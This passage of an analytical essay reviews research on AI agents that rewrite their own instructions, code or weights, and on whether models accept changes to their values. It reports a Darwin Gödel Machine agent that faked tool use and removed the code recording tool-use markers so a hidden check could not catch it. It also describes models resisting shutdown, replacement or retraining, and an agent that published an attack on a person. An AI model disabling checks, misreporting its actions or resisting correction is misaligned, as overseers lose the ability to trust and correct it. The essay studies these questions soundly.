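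The agent may have written the lines itself. It had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could have picked up ideas there. But the free-speech rule misspells "amendment", which suggests a human author, and an agent that followed the file's instructions would have told its operator about any edit. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote several lines and the agent added others. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI.

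*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites the case as documented personality drift. To prevent such drift, the researchers let none of their own agents write to SOUL.md. That was a sensible precaution, but the case doesn't establish that an agent became aggressive by editing itself.

### Models that write their own instructions

Stroganov found that models kept the same core of stated values through many rewrites, and also recorded when they chose to stop rewriting. Six models from 2024 and 2025 each began with no standing instructions. A model could draft some, test them in conversations, adopt or discard the draft, and then either continue or declare itself finished. In a third of the 54 runs, the model had no assigned goal and could stop at once. In the others, Stroganov asked it to make itself happier or better.

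Even in the 18 runs without a goal, every model wrote itself at least one set of instructions. This is weak evidence of an inclination to self-modify, because the models had tools for rewriting themselves and nothing else to do. They were also filling an empty file, which is less drastic than replacing existing values. The request affected how often models then declared themselves finished, which they did in 15 of the 18 runs without a goal, 9 of the 18 happiness runs and 7 of the 18 improvement runs.

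The models differed from one another even more. To test whether the edits in the improvement runs had helped, Stroganov had each model compare answers from before and after an edit, without telling it which was which. Stroganov counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the order of the two answers was reversed.

| Model | Runs it chose to end | Drafts it discarded | Edits judged better / worse / no clear difference |
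|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

GPT-4o went through 101 versions of its instructions in one run without stopping, and none of the edits tested detectably changed its answers. Grok-4 once added "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward". The two Claude models discarded most of their drafts and always stopped within ten versions. So some models will rewrite their instructions for almost no reason, but they may not change their weights as readily.

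The request also affected what the models wrote. When Stroganov asked GPT-4o to make itself happier, it gradually stopped describing itself as an AI. In 8 of the 18 happiness runs, the final instructions no longer mentioned a user. In the runs without a goal, a search for words about domination, deception and power-seeking found none.

Agents revise themselves less often when they have other things to do. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) placed 25 agents in a simulated desert where they needed water to survive. All ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, with characters ranging from deeply helpful to ruthless. Each agent had a fixed original profile and an editable copy, which listed its values and moral limits. Each agent rated the importance of its new memories from 1 to 10, and when the total reached a threshold, the program prompted it to reflect and decide whether to revise the copy.

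Of the 25 agents in each run, five revised their profiles with the threshold at 40, two at 80, and one at 150. Fewer agents made revisions when higher thresholds gave them fewer chances to reflect, as one would expect if access matters. But the figures don't show how often agents chose not to revise their profiles when they had the chance, because 36 of the 75 agents died during the runs, some probably before they had reflected.

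In a longer set of runs, the agents added 111 moral limits to their profiles, 27 of them about self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Ng and colleagues warn that this may not be a real change in values. The program showed each agent its old and current profiles side by side, which may have suggested that it should have changed.

### When the wording matters

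An agent may behave exactly as before after rewriting its description of itself, but the wording sometimes affects its work. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents short statements of values and had them improve programs over 15 sessions. One statement favoured openness to change and told the agent to prefer bold transformations to safe adjustments. Another favoured conservation, its opposite in the psychological theory the researchers used. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 5.

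Liang and colleagues compared final scores across six tasks, with ten runs per task for each statement. Against agents without values, agents with the openness statement won 38 percentage points more often than they lost, while agents with the conservation statement lost 27 points more often than they won. In these runs, the researchers restored the original statement before every session so the agents couldn't change it.

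In a variation, the agents could revise their statements of values. The differences between the groups shrank, as the best statements became less useful and the worst became less harmful. The agents may have moved every statement towards the model's usual habits. Agents that began with the most useful values lost some of their benefit, even though they were trying to improve their programs.

Restoring an agent's original self-description may not restore its original behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a small experiment in which the researcher replaced an agent's cautious self-description with a decisive one and let the agent build up memories. When the researcher restored the cautious description but kept the memories, the agent remained more decisive than at the start.

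### Code around a fixed model

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that changes its code only when it can prove that the change will help. In practice, most changes can't be proven to help, so the Darwin version makes the change and tests the result.

The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it chooses an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the records of its own tests, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Keeping weaker agents lets the system return to an idea that didn't help at first.

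After 80 rounds, the best agents solved at least twice as many tasks as the first agent. SWE-bench tests agents on problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot tests them in several programming languages. In the last two rows, Zhang and colleagues kept the code that the agents had written but replaced the underlying model.

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
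| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

Much of the improvement was probably real, since the gains carried over to other models, but picking the best agent from many noisy scores tends to overstate its ability. Among other changes, the agents learned to replace a few lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon slowed, so improving the agent that made the edits seems to have helped.

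The model's weights stayed the same, and the agents couldn't change how the system chose among them. The system told each agent to improve itself and discarded any that could no longer edit code. It would presumably also have discarded an agent that refused to make edits, so the agents had little opportunity to hold back from changing themselves.

One edit went against the researchers' instructions. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote that it had used a tool when it hadn't, and even invented the tool's output. Zhang and colleagues tried to get the system to fix this. Their program inserted special markers whenever the agent really used a tool, and a hidden check searched the agent's ordinary text for copies of those markers, which meant that the agent was faking tool use.

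One agent got a perfect score of 2 after only two edits in its lineage. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the check could not detect the faking, which continued. Another agent made real progress on the problem but scored only 1.67. The researchers found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the checking code.

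A comment in the edited code described the change as a switch to a more structured format. The agent may have been trying to defeat the check or thought it was tidying up. The result was the same either way, because the system kept whatever scored well. An agent's edits can therefore disable supervision even if the agent never wanted to escape it.

Later systems have more freedom to change themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how productive its descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Hyperagents, another 2026 system, can also edit the procedure that produces their next edits, and have done so. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains in more than one field.

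Other designers have blocked their systems from changing some parts of themselves. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a self-developing coding agent whose constitution has five core principles that the agent can't delete or demote. Several models review each change the agent makes to itself, and its operator must always be able to stop it immediately. If such an agent never changes its core principles, that may only mean that the restrictions work.

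### Weights

A language model can also help to change its own weights. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, introduced a system called SEAL, in which a model writes material for its own training. In one experiment, the model reads a passage and lists facts that follow from it. The program then trains the model on the passage and the list:

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

Here θ is the old weights, θ′ is the new weights, and SE is the self-edit, the material the model wrote. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights so the model is more likely to produce text like its training examples. The updated model then answers questions without seeing the passage. The program tries several self-edits for each passage, keeps the one that leads to the best answers, and trains the model to write similar self-edits.

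Zweiger and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model. The table shows how many questions it answered correctly after different kinds of training.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own list, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
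| Passage and the model's own list, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After practice, the small model wrote training material for itself that worked slightly better than material from the much larger GPT-4.1. In another experiment, an even smaller model chose settings for its own training, including how fast to learn, before attempting visual puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer in 72.5% of attempts, up from 20% before SEAL. But the test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles the model could solve with the right settings.

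The model also forgot some of what it had learned. As Zweiger and colleagues trained it on a series of passages, it gradually got worse at questions about the earlier ones, though it never collapsed completely. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check to SEAL that can reject an edit that would cause too much forgetting, or reduce its effect. Neither the forgetting test nor this check covered values, which depend on the same weights and might also be vulnerable.

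In SEAL, researchers chose the passages, asked the model for a list, wrote the program that updated the weights, and decided to reward correct answers. The model never had to decide whether changing itself was a good idea. It had more control over the puzzle training, where it picked the settings, but the researchers still assigned the task. SEAL shows that a model can write useful edits to its own weights, but not what would lead a model to choose to make them.

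### Whether models would accept new values

Researchers can also ask models whether they would accept a change to themselves. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) described a maintainer who wanted to replace one part of a model's deployment, such as its goal, its preferences or its weights. Everything else would stay the same, including how well the system worked, so the model had no practical reason to object. The model could approve or reject the change.

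Hao and Ho first trained versions of five openly available models to give different answers about what "I" refers to. One version learned that "I" meant its weights, another its goal, and others their preferences, their model family or the process currently running. Each learned from 1,200 short dialogues that contained no wishes or value judgements.

On average, each version became more likely to reject losing whatever it had learned to call itself. Rejections rose by 45 percentage points for the weights version, 52 for the running process, 27 for the model family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. But of the 20 average changes in how the versions responded to losing something else, 14 were towards accepting the loss.

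Resistance to a change of values may therefore depend on how a model has learned to describe itself. It can also disappear when the situation changes slightly. The version that identified with its weights agreed to be shut down in 74% of cases when an identical copy would take over, but in only 18% when the replacement was an unrelated system. The version that identified with its goal accepted an identical replacement in 95% of cases. An AGI that thought of itself this way might readily move to new hardware but still object to a new goal.

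These are answers to hypothetical proposals, and models may answer according to rules they have learned. Hao and Ho note that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, forbids them to pursue self-preservation as an end in itself. A model that follows those rules might approve a change without having an opinion about its own values. Some models have also acted to keep their values from being retrained, so it would be unwise to rely on what a model says it would accept.

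Hao and Ho asked whether models would accept someone else's edit, not whether they would make one themselves. An AI could reject a maintainer's new values and still rewrite its own, or accept the maintainer's changes and never think of making any. When Hao and Ho gave models control over a successor, the versions that could see a copy as themselves tended to build the successor as their own continuation. That is closer to a choice about self-modification, but the researchers had assigned them the task.

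### Access and preference

People tend to give AIs access to shallow things first, which may explain why these cases seem to fit the idea that AIs change shallow things first. Agents edit notes and instructions in everyday use, while changes to weights happen mainly in laboratories. The Darwin Gödel Machine didn't change its weights because Zhang and colleagues had frozen them. SEAL didn't rewrite its code because its job was to produce training material and settings. MJ Rathbun ran on models from several companies, and an agent that rents a model can't normally retrain it.

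There is no natural order in the dates either. In the spring of 2025, laboratory systems were changing their own code (the Darwin Gödel Machine) and weights (SEAL), before the OpenClaw cases and before agents with editable soul files became common.

Access alone doesn't determine what a system changes. With identical tools, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped rewriting its instructions in every run and GPT-4o almost never stopped, so the models must have had different dispositions. The OpenClaw agent on the Jetson was free to change its SOUL.md but left most of it alone. The agent that removed the markers went beyond what its instructions allowed. But each of these choices involved only one layer. None of the systems had a problem that it could solve equally well by editing its notes, its code or its weights, so there is no way to tell which it would prefer.

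A fairer test would give one agent all of these options. Suppose an openly available model does paid office work in a sealed-off computer system and keeps losing points because it rushes. It could simply decide to slow down, or it could leave itself a note, add a rule to its standing instructions, write code that checks its work, or retrain itself on examples of careful work. The experimenters would not tell it to modify itself, because then the test would measure whether it follows instructions.

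The researchers would have to make the four edits equally easy, effective and permissible. Language models have had far more practice at writing notes than at retraining themselves, so the agent should first try every tool on an unrelated problem. It should also know how often each edit works. The researchers would present the tools in random order, in case the agent picks the first one.

If the agent had no preference among the four edits, each would come first in about 50 of 200 runs that included an edit, give or take 12. If the agent edited its notes first in 120 of those runs, that would be good evidence that it preferred to edit them. The researchers would separately count the runs in which the agent changed its approach without editing anything, since these should be common if the claim is true.

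Researchers could then measure how strong the preference was by deducting points each time the agent used a tool. Suppose the deduction was one point for either a note or a round of retraining. If the agent still chose the note when its deduction rose to five points, avoiding retraining would be worth at least four points to it. If it switched as soon as the deduction for notes rose slightly, its preference would be weak. An agent that always used the tool with the smallest deduction would have no detectable preference for mild changes, even if it had only ever edited notes in ordinary use.

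The researchers could separate permission from ability by leaving all the tools working but forbidding some in certain runs. An agent that stopped retraining itself only when someone forbade it would be following rules. In other runs, retraining could be the only option that worked, so the agent would have to retrain itself or live with the problem. Making the problem worse would show how good a reason the agent needed to retrain itself.

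The experiment would need a second version in which the fault was in the agent's values, such as caring too much about speed, rather than in a skill. If the claim is right, the agent should be more reluctant to retrain in that case. If the reluctance disappeared when the researchers guaranteed to restore the old weights on request, the agent was probably worried about making a mistake, but if it remained, the agent might object to becoming something different even temporarily.

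Even a clear result would apply only to the models tested. A language model might choose notes because people write about AIs that keep notes, but a brain-like AGI that had learned its motives from reward could choose differently.
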